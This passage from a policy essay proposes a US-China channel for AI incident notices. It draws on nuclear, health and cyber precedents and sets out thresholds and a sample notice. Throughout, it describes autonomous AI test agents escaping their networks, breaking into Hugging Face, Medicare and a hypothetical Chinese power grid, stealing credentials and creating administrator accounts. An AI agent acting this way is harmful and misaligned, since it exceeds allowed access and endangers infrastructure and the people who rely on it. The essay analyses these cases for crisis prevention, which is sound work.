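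The dialogue promised for November was supposed to work out the details of the link. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reported around 21 November that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as due that month. By 4 December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting had taken place or been postponed, though officials may have met quietly.

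| Link or meeting | What the governments have announced | What was publicly known by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' hotline | Opened in 1998 | Leaders usually arrange calls beforehand |
| Defense Telephone Link | Agreed in 2008 | In place, but reportedly needs 48 hours' notice |
| Maritime safety meetings | Regular meetings under the 1998 agreement | Officers met on 18–20 November |
| Military crisis working group | Faster work on crisis communications | Officers met on 2–3 November |
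| AI dialogue | Next exchange in or by November | First session in September; no confirmed second one |
| AI incident channel | Agreement to establish it | No public sign that it is working |

American officials who learned of a runaway agent in early December would therefore have had to use an older line, an embassy or personal contacts.

### Who should run the link

Proposals for an AI link differ most over who should be at each end. The Center for American Progress, a think tank in Washington, has called for a "red phone", a name that suggests a president would answer. A president would be a poor contact in the first hours of an AI incident because he would not know which computers the agent was using or how to switch it off, and the call could make a minor accident look like a major crisis.

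Leaders still have to be reachable quickly. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, argues in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that if an incident affected nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure, the leaders of both countries should hear about it soon. A power grid would probably qualify. Duty officers would then need the authority to wake someone senior, but the leaders would not have to run the link themselves.

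The militaries have the advantage of an existing line and officers on duty at night. Chinese officers may also help decide how to respond to an attack on the grid, so they would need to see any notice. But military contacts were among the first that Beijing cut in 2022. A call from the Pentagon about an intruder in a power grid could also reinforce suspicion that the Pentagon was behind the intrusion.

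The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, where Karson and Koh work, proposes pairing diplomats with technical agencies. The US State Department would work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests advanced AI models. China's Foreign Ministry would work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet and many AI services. Diplomats can speak for their governments and know how the other side will read a phrase, while technical staff can find the right person at a laboratory and understand what that person tells them. The institute also suggests a standing dialogue, called AIRID, and a three-tier scale of incidents.

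This seems the best of the published arrangements, because an AI incident needs both kinds of knowledge at once. Washington and Moscow recognised the same need in 2013, when they set up separate cyber links for engineers, duty officers and political advisers. The arrangement's weak point is staffing outside office hours. The American centre tests models and works on standards, so it would have to hire people to answer messages at night and at weekends, or pass that job to an office that already works around the clock. Both governments would also have to tell their own security agencies what the link had received, or a notice could fail to reach them, as Norway's did in 1995.

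The arrangement taking shape appears to run through the trade talks instead. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the first AI dialogue, UDN reports, and officials also prepared the November meeting within the trade talks. This makes practical sense because the trade negotiators meet often, have their leaders' trust and have recently been able to reach agreements, unlike the AI delegations in Geneva. But the Treasury does not run a watch centre for computer intrusions, so its officials could negotiate the link and then hand it to others to operate.

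The two governments also have to choose between building a new line and using an existing one. An existing line would be quicker to set up and has already been secured. However, neither of the two main phone lines between Washington and Beijing is suited to messages full of internet addresses and login times. The United States could send these messages through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already sends formatted messages to Moscow day and night, but Beijing would have to set up a counterpart.

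Ruhl argued in 2024 for a hotline specifically for AI incidents. A dedicated line would let the two sides write forms for such incidents and keep an accident away from channels associated with war. It could be simple, since a secure text link and a list of duty officers would meet most of the need. The older phone lines could then serve as a back-up and let leaders talk if the technical staff could not calm the situation.

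Another choice is whether notification should be voluntary. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, sets out what Beijing might want. It calls for agreement on which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and for some consequence when a government fails to report. It also cites a Chinese source close to the negotiations, who said that time was short in September and the two sides left specific problems for November. Posts from such accounts often reflect official thinking, but they are not negotiating positions.

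After the September summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, wrote that dialogue could not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan, and that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control". A duty to report incidents need not give foreigners any control over American AI, but it might be hard to persuade this administration to accept a penalty for failing to report them.

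A penalty for withholding notice would be hard to apply in any case, because a rival would struggle to prove that officials knew of an incident and kept quiet. If a laboratory discovers a break-in after 55 days, as OpenAI did in Australia, its government can truthfully say that it knew nothing earlier. A voluntary arrangement with detailed written procedures therefore seems more promising as a start. An official who wanted to send a notice at night could point to the procedures instead of asking his superiors to invent a policy.

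Some Americans have suggested starting outside the federal government. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that Washington might move slowly and that California could go first in building trust and rules. California could help by requiring its laboratories to report foreign break-ins, but it could not tell Beijing what the American government had or hadn't ordered, which is the assurance Beijing would most want.

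### Objections from both capitals

Some Americans worry that Beijing will demand concessions in return for the link. There is evidence for this in Geneva, where Chinese delegates turned the discussion to export controls, and in the contacts that Beijing cut off in 2022. China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial published two days after Bessent's speech, complains that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China. The two governments have made such bargaining easier by running the AI dialogue through the trade talks, since the same officials may deal with chips, tariffs and incident notices. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

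If Beijing makes the link conditional on chip sales, Washington can refuse. China has its own reason to want the link, because Americans would use it to warn China about break-ins caused by American accidents. If Beijing held out for chip sales, it would give up that early warning in return for leverage. Chinese officials might still do so, especially if they thought Washington needed the link more.

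Events in November were mildly encouraging. Washington tightened its chip restrictions days before the Shenzhen summit, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The maritime safety meeting in Shanghai still went ahead, and Beijing promised more cooperation on AI. But Beijing also wanted to protect the trade truce and Xi's friendly relations with Trump, and it may behave differently when those incentives weaken.

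A second American worry is that Beijing will not answer. Its record justifies the worry, and no treaty wording could guarantee an answer. But the link could still help while Chinese leaders refused to speak to Washington. If American officials sent a text message listing the network addresses the agent was using, Chinese engineers could block them. The duty officers would need standing permission to read and pass on messages during a political freeze. The governments could test this by continuing routine messages through the next dispute. If the test failed, Washington would at least know to try another route before an emergency.

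Chinese officials have long objected to American proposals for crisis safeguards, comparing them to a seat belt for a driver who intends to speed. They say American ships and planes come too close to China, and a hotline would make it safer for them to keep doing so. They could similarly argue that an AI incident link would let American laboratories test dangerous agents carelessly, because Washington could always apologise afterwards.

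The argument has some force, since a government that expects understanding after an accident has less reason to prevent one. But laboratory staff are unlikely to set their firewall rules with the diplomatic consequences in mind. The better evidence from the sea also counts against the argument. After 1972, American and Soviet officers used their yearly meetings to complain about dangerous practices, and some of those practices stopped. Beijing could use regular reviews of AI incidents in the same way. If American notices kept describing the same mistake, Chinese officials could cite the written record and ask what the laboratories had done about it.

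China's deeper suspicion is that Washington will use safety talks to hold it back. Sullivan's remark about a trap shows that American officials know of this suspicion, and Bessent's boast about being in the lead will not have eased it. An incident link gives Beijing less to fear than most AI agreements would, because it does not limit what either country can build. Talks about testing models before release are more sensitive, and if Washington tied the link to shared testing rules, Chinese officials might reasonably see the link as a way to draw China into rules meant to hold it back.

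The link has opponents in the United States. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI research centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May that American policymakers had almost no appetite for formal talks with China on governing AI. Kratsios's warning in September suggests that some of this resistance remained after the agreement. Bringing more countries into the discussion, as Yuyuan Tantian hopes, would probably strengthen that resistance, so the two governments may do better to keep the link narrow and bilateral. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that relations allow. He told a panel that China is close enough behind in AI to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees the dialogue as a possible confidence-building measure.

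Both sides also risk revealing sensitive information when they use the link. An American warning about an escaped agent could reveal what an unreleased model can do and which weaknesses the agent found in Chinese systems. A Chinese reply could reveal how well China's defenders can see an intruder. Paul Triolo, the consultant who wants domestic reporting systems first, told VOA that the link could stay useful in periods of high tension, but that its durability would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information. At the power company, the Chinese engineers would need the agent's addresses, the accounts it had created and a way to confirm that it had stopped, but not the model itself or a description of how the laboratory had trained it.

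## When to notify and what to say

Even if the laboratory has told Washington about the break-in and a link to Beijing is working, American officials still have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report, and then write the message. Governments have already had to agree on rules for reporting incidents involving nuclear weapons, nuclear power stations and infectious diseases.

### Nuclear weapons and unexplained events

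Washington and Moscow signed the Accidents Measures Agreement on 30 September 1971. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), it came out of the talks on limiting nuclear weapons, where both delegations were worried about an accidental war.

Article 2 requires each government to notify the other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. Because the article covers unexplained incidents, a government cannot wait to learn the cause before giving notice. The government whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

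Article 3 requires a side to tell the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference, and this could create a risk of war. A similar rule for AI would have helped during the hypothetical weekend. Beijing had a report on the intruder 56 hours before anybody at the laboratory read the logs, and a message from Beijing that night would have given American officials a reason to start calling laboratories.

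Most of the two governments' crisis messages are secret, so it is hard to judge how well they have complied. The false alarm of November 1979 came close to what Article 3 describes, but Brezhnev's complaint five days later relied partly on press reports, so Washington had apparently not given him a satisfactory account. American officials could have argued that the alarm never created a risk of war, because their officers recognised it as false within minutes. The agreement lets each government judge the risk for itself, and a government embarrassed by a computer error has a reason to decide that the risk was small.

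### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

When a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government told its neighbours nothing for two days, until Swedish instruments detected the radioactivity. Governments adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) that September, and it took effect a month later. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) counted 133 parties, including a few international organisations.

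A government must notify if a release of radioactive material has happened or is likely, and if it may cross a border and affect another country's safety. This applies even if nobody has been hurt. The duty covers private companies as well as the state. An AI agreement would also have to cover private companies, since they run the laboratories.

The convention requires the government to first tell the affected countries "forthwith" what kind of accident happened, when and where. It then has to promptly supply the details it has at the time, which may include an "assumed or established cause". After that, it sends further information at intervals and answers questions. In the Medicare case, OpenAI instead spent at least 29 days preparing before it sent its first message.

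The convention's list of covered facilities does not mention nuclear weapons, though governments may report other accidents voluntarily. Intelligence agencies would probably want a similar exemption for their own AI agents. Governments would then not have to report a case like the earlier example, in which an agent that an agency sends to read a ministry's e-mail gets into the power grid.

The government responsible for the accident also decides whether it is significant for other countries. In autumn 2017, stations across much of Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Scientists identified the southern Urals as the most likely source, but Russia denied that its plants were responsible, and no government has acknowledged the release. The amounts over most of Europe were too small to endanger people, so whoever was responsible could claim that the convention did not apply. An American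 official could reason the same way about an AI agent that had only read some files.

### The four questions of the health regulations

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, contain the most detailed test. Governments must always notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS or a new type of human influenza, because even one case is unusual and may have serious consequences. For most other events, officials work through WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, which asks four questions:

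1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to at least two of the questions is yes, the government has to notify. The fourth question is the most useful precedent for AI because it concerns how other governments may react, regardless of what the disease does. The danger at the power company was also mostly in how Beijing might react.

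*Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* explains that national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report and another 24 to notify WHO. If WHO hears of an outbreak some other way and asks about it, the government has 24 hours to reply. According to the article, local delays are likely to matter more than delays between the capital and WHO. In the Medicare case, too, most of the 84 days passed before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to report.

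Under the flow chart, officials who know too little to answer the questions should not notify yet and should reassess later. In the meantime, the government can consult WHO, which generally doesn't share what it learns at that stage with other countries. Amendments adopted in 2024 strengthened this provision by changing "may" keep WHO informed to "should", according to the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). (The United States rejected the amendments in 2025.) Under a UK government protocol, officials may talk to WHO about a strongly suspected case of an always-notify disease before a laboratory has confirmed it.

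Compliance has been mixed. For *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences*, Packer, Halabi and colleagues (2021) questioned the national offices that send these notices, and 121 of 196 replied. The regulations allow only 24 hours, but 69 per cent said they usually notified WHO 24 to 48 hours after deciding that they had to, and 28 per cent said they took 48 to 72 hours. More than a third needed clearance from other ministries. Forty-one per cent said a lack of authority affected how quickly they notified, and 40 per cent said the same of possible damage to their country's image. The real delays may have been longer, since these officials were describing their own offices.

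A few weeks after the survey closed, the first known cases of COVID-19 appeared in China. According to *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, slow local reporting delayed the global response by several weeks. But governments do use the system in less dramatic cases. By December 2011 the United States had 24 reported events on WHO's secure website, including an oil spill, and half of the 24 were connected with influenza, according to *Assessment of Public Health Events through International Health Regulations, United States, 2007–2011*.

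### The Norwegian rocket

Norway did almost everything right before the 1995 rocket launch that alarmed Russia. On 25 January, Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, to study the northern lights. It was bigger and flew higher than the rockets usually launched there. To Russian radar crews it looked like a missile from an American submarine, possibly the start of a larger attack. Specialists disagree about how seriously President Yeltsin and his generals took the alarm. The rocket fell into the sea near Spitsbergen, far from Russia, after about 24 minutes.

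Norway had notified the Russian foreign ministry weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the radar crews. It gave a range of dates instead of a fixed time because the scientists needed the right conditions in the sky.

Norway could not fix the Russian bureaucracy, but a sender can make a notice less likely to get lost by naming the offices that need to see it and asking one of them to confirm receipt. A second message on the morning of the launch would also have helped, because a warning several weeks old is easy to forget. For an AI incident in a power grid, Washington should ask the people defending the grid to confirm that they have the notice, and treat a reply from the foreign ministry alone as incomplete.

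### Where to draw the line for AI

Neither Washington nor Beijing has published a threshold for AI incidents. Christopher LaRoche argues, in an article summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria for when to notify, a technical event could be misread as an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

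Paul Triolo suggested one of the widest triggers, telling VOA that the governments would probably notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. This would cover the power company from the first login, and also an agent that guessed the password of a restaurant's website in Chengdu.

Kyle Chan expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The power company incident would not qualify, because no one lost power. Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. In the invented weekend scenario, the laboratory could easily make this distinction, but Beijing could not, because it would not know which of the two it faced.

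Karson and Koh define an incident more narrowly than Triolo does. They count a malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system if it endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". They exclude slow problems, such as a model that gradually gets worse at its job. The power company is a borderline case, because an intruder who can black out a province endangers life and property, but a few engineers could remove this one by closing an account. Karson and Koh also want other mechanisms to handle incidents that are clearly hostile and the work of a state. That makes sense once the facts are established, but officials should not use the exclusion to keep an incident off the link while they are still arguing about who did it.

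Karson and Koh also propose three tiers for when and how officials would use the link, though their post does not define them. They draw on the Frontier Model Forum (2026), an association of AI companies, which distinguishes three categories: continuing informal information sharing, formal reports triggered by particular events, and incident response, in which the affected parties exchange information in real time. The tiers may follow the same division. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose that a standing group of officials work out the shared definitions and notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards.

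Numerical thresholds are easier to apply than phrases like "large-scale". *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, a short policy memo, proposes that governments report any incident that kills or seriously harms more than one person, costs over $200,000, or involves a serious breach or disruption of critical infrastructure for more than an hour. The incident at the power company would probably meet the last condition. But the memo also proposes a deadline of 48 hours after the incident, which would have passed on Sunday evening in California, before anybody at the laboratory had looked at the logs. The deadline for governments should instead start when a government official learns of the incident, and companies need a separate deadline.

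The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls an event an AI incident if it has led to harm and an AI hazard if it plausibly could. Its *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* is meant to let countries describe incidents in the same way while each decides how to respond. These terms would be useful on forms, but a threshold that covered only incidents would probably miss the power company case, which looks more like a hazard.

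Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for this kind of gap. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, and tested them on ten cases to see which they caught. Their scheme calls for immediate escalation, before anyone has confirmed harm, for three kinds of event: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model, and a developer's loss of control over a model. They argue for acting early when there is little time to intervene, when severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and when nobody can see both the cause and the damage. The first and last conditions fit the power company case well. The last applies because only the laboratory had the agent's logs and only the Chinese engineers could see its effects.

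The scheme also groups minor incidents that share a cause and gives near misses a lower-level alert. The researchers tested their own criteria on only ten cases. One case, the strategic misalignment of an autonomous agent, produced only an alert, so the power company might get only an alert too.

The most suitable trigger for a notification is an action by an autonomous system that could be misinterpreted as an attack. Before the September summit, Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* reported that, under the American proposal, one government could tell the other when this had happened. Such a misinterpretation is what the link is supposed to prevent, and the trigger does not depend on how much damage the agent has done.

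### Too many notices or too few

A low threshold could produce many notices. OpenAI searched billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face break-in. If one run in ten million had included an unauthorised login in China, a billion runs would have produced 100 notices. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers handled about six treaty notices a day, so this volume would be manageable as routine paperwork. But marking every notice urgent would be dangerous, because duty officers would learn to skim them.

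Frequent notices would also reveal far more than a single one. A country that received a hundred of them could track fairly well what unreleased American models can do.

A high threshold for notifying Beijing protects those secrets, but it would keep Washington silent when an explanation could help most. If officials had to wait for a blackout, their first message would sound like an excuse, because Chinese leaders would already be looking for someone to blame.

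The two governments could avoid much of this trade-off by sending two kinds of message. Urgent notices would go out at any hour, and a monthly summary would cover each minor case in a line or two. The nuclear convention and the health regulations both allow voluntary messages about events below the main threshold. The summary could also describe an agent's behaviour in general terms, to avoid revealing much about the model.

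### A four-question test

The following test is the author's own illustration, which borrows from the texts above. No government has adopted it.

1. Has the agent entered a computer system in the other country without permission, or might it have?
2. Could the other government take what the agent did for spying or for preparation for an attack?
3. Could the agent's actions still cause serious harm there, even if they have not yet?
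4. Is the agent still running, or is nobody sure that it has stopped?

If the answer to the first question is no, officials need not notify. If it is yes, they would send an urgent notice if the answer to any of the other three is also yes, and otherwise include the incident in the monthly summary. An incident involving a system that supports nuclear command would always call for an urgent notice, as a case of smallpox does under the health regulations. Officials would have an hour to answer the questions, starting when the first of them hears of the incident.

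A government that doesn't know whether an incident requires notice should treat it as if it does. The International Health Regulations instead let a government wait for more information, which is reasonable for an outbreak because a mistaken notice can keep tourists away for a season. A mistaken notice about an AI agent would mostly cause some embarrassment and take up a few hours of the other side's time, while staying silent could lead the other side to plan a response to an attack that nobody ordered.

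| Question | Medicare access, as of 12 August | One of Anthropic's test incidents | Power company, Monday 9 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entered a foreign system? | Yes | Only if the organisation was abroad | Yes |
| Could look like spying or an attack? | Yes, the agent read internal government files | Depends on what the organisation does | Yes, it copied grid diagrams and created a spare account |
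| Could still cause serious harm? | Unclear, since it had retrieved credentials | Not public | Yes, it could reach the circuit breakers |
| Still running? | No | Presumably not | Yes |
| Result | Urgent notice | Depends on the organisation | Urgent notice |

Under the test, Australia would have been told by 12 August, when OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in, provided that the company told an American official the same day. The Anthropic column looks unhelpful only because the public doesn't know which organisations the models entered. Anthropic's staff could presumably have answered the first two questions in minutes. An incident at a foreign shop where nothing was still at risk would go in the monthly summary, but one at a foreign defence company would need an urgent notice.

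The second question is the weakest part of the test, because American officials have to guess how Beijing will interpret an incident. The two governments could reduce the guesswork by agreeing in advance on a list of systems for which the answer is always yes. Power, water, hospitals, telecommunications and government networks are obvious candidates.

### A first notice for the power company

The health regulations would give officials up to 72 hours from the first urgent report to the notice. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), the European Union's code of practice gives AI companies between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its severity, with updates every four weeks after that. These periods are far too long for a government with an intruder in its power grid, though they may suit a regulator.

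Suppose the staff in the invented case stop the agent at 9.10 on Monday morning, ten minutes after they open the logs, and call Washington. The duty officer sends the first notice at 10.30, which is 1.30 a.m. on Tuesday in Beijing. It might read as follows, with all times in Beijing time.

| Field | Text of the notice | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | An AI agent that an American company was testing entered the network of a power company in your country on Saturday at about 10:00. | Confirmed |
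| Systems touched | The agent entered office computers and the control network. It copied network diagrams, read breaker settings and created an administrator account (name attached). We have found no command to open or close a breaker, but have read only half of the logs. | Confirmed for the logs read so far |
| Cause | A wrong firewall setting probably left a test network connected to the internet. We have found no sign that any person told the agent to enter this company. We are still checking whether any government agency had a part in the test. | Probable |
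| Is the agent still running? | The company stopped it on its own machines on Tuesday at 00:10. We do not know whether it left any program running on the power company's computers. | First sentence confirmed, second unknown |
| Steps taken | The company has disconnected the test network. It is keeping the logs and has locked the copied files so that nobody can open them. | Confirmed |
| What you can do | Disable the attached account, change the factory password on the control software, block the attached addresses and keep your own logs. | Advice |
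| Who needs this | Please pass this to the people defending the power grid, and ask them to confirm to us that they have it. | Request |
| Contact | Duty officer and a Mandarin-speaking engineer, on this link and at the attached numbers, day and night. | – |
| Next update | 03:30, even if we have learned nothing new. | – |

The notice closely follows the list in the nuclear convention, which also includes the time and place, the cause as far as it is known, the likely course of events and the protective measures. The memo that proposed numerical triggers would add a model card, the developer's description of a model's abilities and limits. An engineer removing the agent has little use for a model card, and one for an unreleased model might reveal a lot about it.

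The first message promises a time for the next update because silence afterward could worry Beijing as much as the message itself. If the update is late, Chinese officials will wonder what Washington has found. A short message saying that nothing has changed would prevent that.

### Marking what is uncertain

The third column uses a few fixed labels, which both governments would have to define beforehand in English and Chinese. "Confirmed" means somebody has seen it in the records, "probable" means it is the best explanation so far, and "unknown" means nobody can say yet. Fixed labels are safer than phrases such as "we have reason to believe", which a translator could make stronger or weaker than the writer intended.

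Officials should be especially careful when they say they found nothing. OpenAI later had to correct its first message to Australia about credentials. That message may have honestly reported what staff had found by then, but it would have done less damage if it had also mentioned which records they had not yet checked. The words "have read only half of the logs" in the power-company notice make a later correction look like progress instead of a retraction.

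For the same reason, the notice does not flatly deny that the American government was involved. A duty officer can't know within an hour what every intelligence agency has been doing, and one false denial would make all later notices less believable. The line about government agencies may well worry Beijing for two hours. The 03:30 update should say whether any agency was involved, if possible, so after sending the notice the officer should first call whoever can answer for the agencies.

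### What to leave out

The notice should include only what the Chinese engineers need to shut the agent out and understand its traces, so it should omit the model's name and its scores on other tests. It has to include the factory password, but it shouldn't criticize the power company's security, because that would only cause offence. It also shouldn't speculate about criminals or third countries. Apologies and statements about legal responsibility can wait for diplomats, because having lawyers approve every word would delay the notice for hours.

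Deciding what to disclose is hardest when the agent has exploited a software flaw. Suppose it got in through a previously unknown flaw in control software that American power companies also use. If Washington described the flaw, Chinese hackers could use it against American grids before anyone repaired it. In its first notice, Washington could instead tell the engineers which service to switch off, while the laboratory informed the software's maker, and then send the full description once a repair was available. This fits Chan's suggestion, reported by EconoTimes, that cooperation might begin with limited technical exchanges that don't reveal sensitive details.

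Withholding details of the flaw may protect less than officials hope, because the agent's traces are already in the power company's logs and good Chinese engineers might work out the flaw from them. Washington should therefore assume that the secret won't last long and push the software's maker to fix the flaw quickly.

### Why a government might still keep quiet

A government that reports an accident admits that something under its jurisdiction went wrong, and gives the other side something to use against it in public. Health officials have similar fears. In the survey by Packer and colleagues, 53 per cent said that worry about what WHO would do with their information affected how promptly they notified, and 33 per cent named possible damage to tourism or trade. Such worries are reasonable, because countries that report honestly could lose visitors and trade. *Trust, risk, and the challenge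 of information sharing during a health emergency* cites research which found that over 30 per cent of governments ignored official travel advice during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, and notes that many imposed blanket travel bans early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

Washington could fear something similar after an honest notice about the power company. Beijing might publish it, ban the laboratory's products or bring it up in the next round of trade talks. The governments could lower this risk by agreeing that notices stay confidential for a fixed period, as the nuclear convention allows when the sender asks for it. They could also agree that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility. Neither promise would be enforceable, but a government that broke one would probably receive fewer warnings.

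Staying silent is also riskier than it looks when the victim is likely to find the intruder anyway. The power company's alarm went off three hours after the agent logged in. Beijing would learn of the break-in whether or not Washington reported it, so the notice could change only what Chinese officials believed about it.

This argument is weaker when the victim has noticed nothing, as in Australia. A government that hides such an incident may well never be found out, and careful drafting won't change that. Its longer-term reason to disclose the incident is that it wants the other side to do the same. If American officials want to hear about the first Chinese agent that gets into an American hospital, they will have to notify Beijing of some incidents they could have kept secret.

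## How the state that was hit can tell malfunction from attack

Until a notice arrives from Washington, Chinese investigators can judge only from the intrusion itself. Their conclusion matters because an attack and an accident may call for opposite responses, as they did for the players in Smith and colleagues' RAND exercise. Investigators have struggled to identify intruders before. In February 1998, American officials suspected Iraq of computer break-ins that teenagers had carried out. In July 2026, the AI company Hugging Face removed an intruder from its systems and took another week to learn that it was a large group of OpenAI's test agents.

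### From technical traces to a government's intent

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) is the best-known account of how attribution works. Rid and Buchanan argue that investigators gradually reduce uncertainty on three levels: tactical, operational and strategic. They object to treating a case as either solvable or unsolvable.

At the tactical level, investigators work out how the intruder got in and what it did. At the power company, they would copy the login records, list the commands in the order they were run and note the new administrator account. Good engineers can be nearly certain of these facts within a day or so, unless the intruder has tampered with the logs.

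On the operational level, investigators build a picture of the whole operation and whoever ran it. They check whether the same addresses or tools turned up in earlier break-ins, and how much the intruder already knew about the company. An AI agent makes some of the usual clues less useful. Human intruders tend to keep office hours, which can reveal their time zone, but an agent works through the night. Thousands of actions in a weekend once suggested a large team, but one employee can now set them off before going home. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the operator's speed and autonomy in the Hugging Face case as new, but its moves as familiar. Investigators may therefore guess from the pace that software did the work without learning who started it.

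On the strategic level, officials ask who is responsible and why. They can't learn from the power company's files whether somebody in Washington gave an order. An intercepted order would settle the matter, but the lack of one proves little, since Beijing presumably never sees most American orders. Without one, officials have to judge from what Washington would gain from the intrusion, how it has behaved before and how bad current relations are. Two careful analysts could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether Washington was responsible. Rid and Buchanan write that attribution "is what states make of it", and that on the strategic level it depends on what is at stake politically. With a power grid at stake, Chinese leaders may demand an answer before the evidence supports one.

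States have become better at attributing cyber attacks, though the work remains tedious, according to Egloff in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*. But most of their practice has been with human intruders. Rid and Buchanan describe the task as matching an offender to an offence, which assumes there is an offender. *Act and Actor Attribution in Cyberspace* (2014) treats the act and the actor as separate problems. In its opening example, customers can't reach their banks' websites. An Islamist group claims responsibility, a senator blames Iran, and researchers disagree about whether the group did it. The article also discusses whether the event counts as an attack. Beijing could correctly name the laboratory in California as the source and still mistake a malfunction for an attack.

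### Solar Sunrise

On 1 February 1998, someone began breaking into unclassified computers at American military bases. By 25 February, the FBI knew of at least 11 compromised systems. The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, began while Iraq was keeping weapons inspectors out of several sites and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2023) show why officials suspected Iraq. The intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems that the military needed to move its forces to the Gulf. Investigators also found that the intruders had come through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. An FBI memo noted that the "scale and timing" of the intrusions had caused major concern at the Pentagon.

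Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre told President Clinton early on that the intrusions might be the first shots of a real cyber war, perhaps by Iraq, according to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*. But the Pentagon never settled on that explanation. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes Hamre saying that after about a week "we became convinced that it was probably hackers", though the foreign connection kept him from being sure.

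The intruders had passed through other people's computers, and records from those computers helped correct the mistake. Harvard University handed over its records on 13 February. The owner of a private machine they had used met an Air Force investigator and agreed to stop the machine from deleting old logs. After about three weeks, investigators identified two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, who had been guided by an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum. The FBI arrested the two Californians in late February.

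All the evidence that pointed to Iraq also fitted the teenagers. Military networks attract people who want to show off. Hamre said outsiders had been probing the Pentagon's computers every day for several years, so some break-ins were bound to coincide with a crisis. Emirnet presumably had many customers who had nothing to do with Baghdad. The break-ins relied on an operating system weakness for which a patch was available, so the intruders didn't need a government's resources.

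Chinese investigators would find it harder to correct such a mistake. Harvard and Cloverdale were in the United States, where the FBI could ask people for help or apply for a court order. The machines between the power company and the laboratory would also be in the United States, but a Chinese court order has no force there. Hamre also had three weeks, during which the intruders did little damage.

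### What Hugging Face saw

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. Its staff cut off the intruder on 13 July 2026 and made the break-in public three days later. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) blamed an "autonomous agent framework" that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend, using a swarm of short-lived machines. The intruder had read internal datasets and collected passwords and keys. The company used AI to sort more than 17,000 logged events and separate real damage from what it took to be decoys. It had also reported the incident to law enforcement.

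This was good tactical work. The staff even noticed that the intruder's software seemed to build on a tool for security research. But they didn't know which AI model was behind it, and suggested that it might be a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had broken or an open one with no restrictions. Either way, they assumed there was an attacker, and their statement does not mention an escaped laboratory test. Investigators who don't consider malfunction are likely to treat every later clue as information about an enemy.

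The two companies identified the source of the break-in only when they compared records, according to OpenAI's technical report. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later, an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account where the agents kept their files. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

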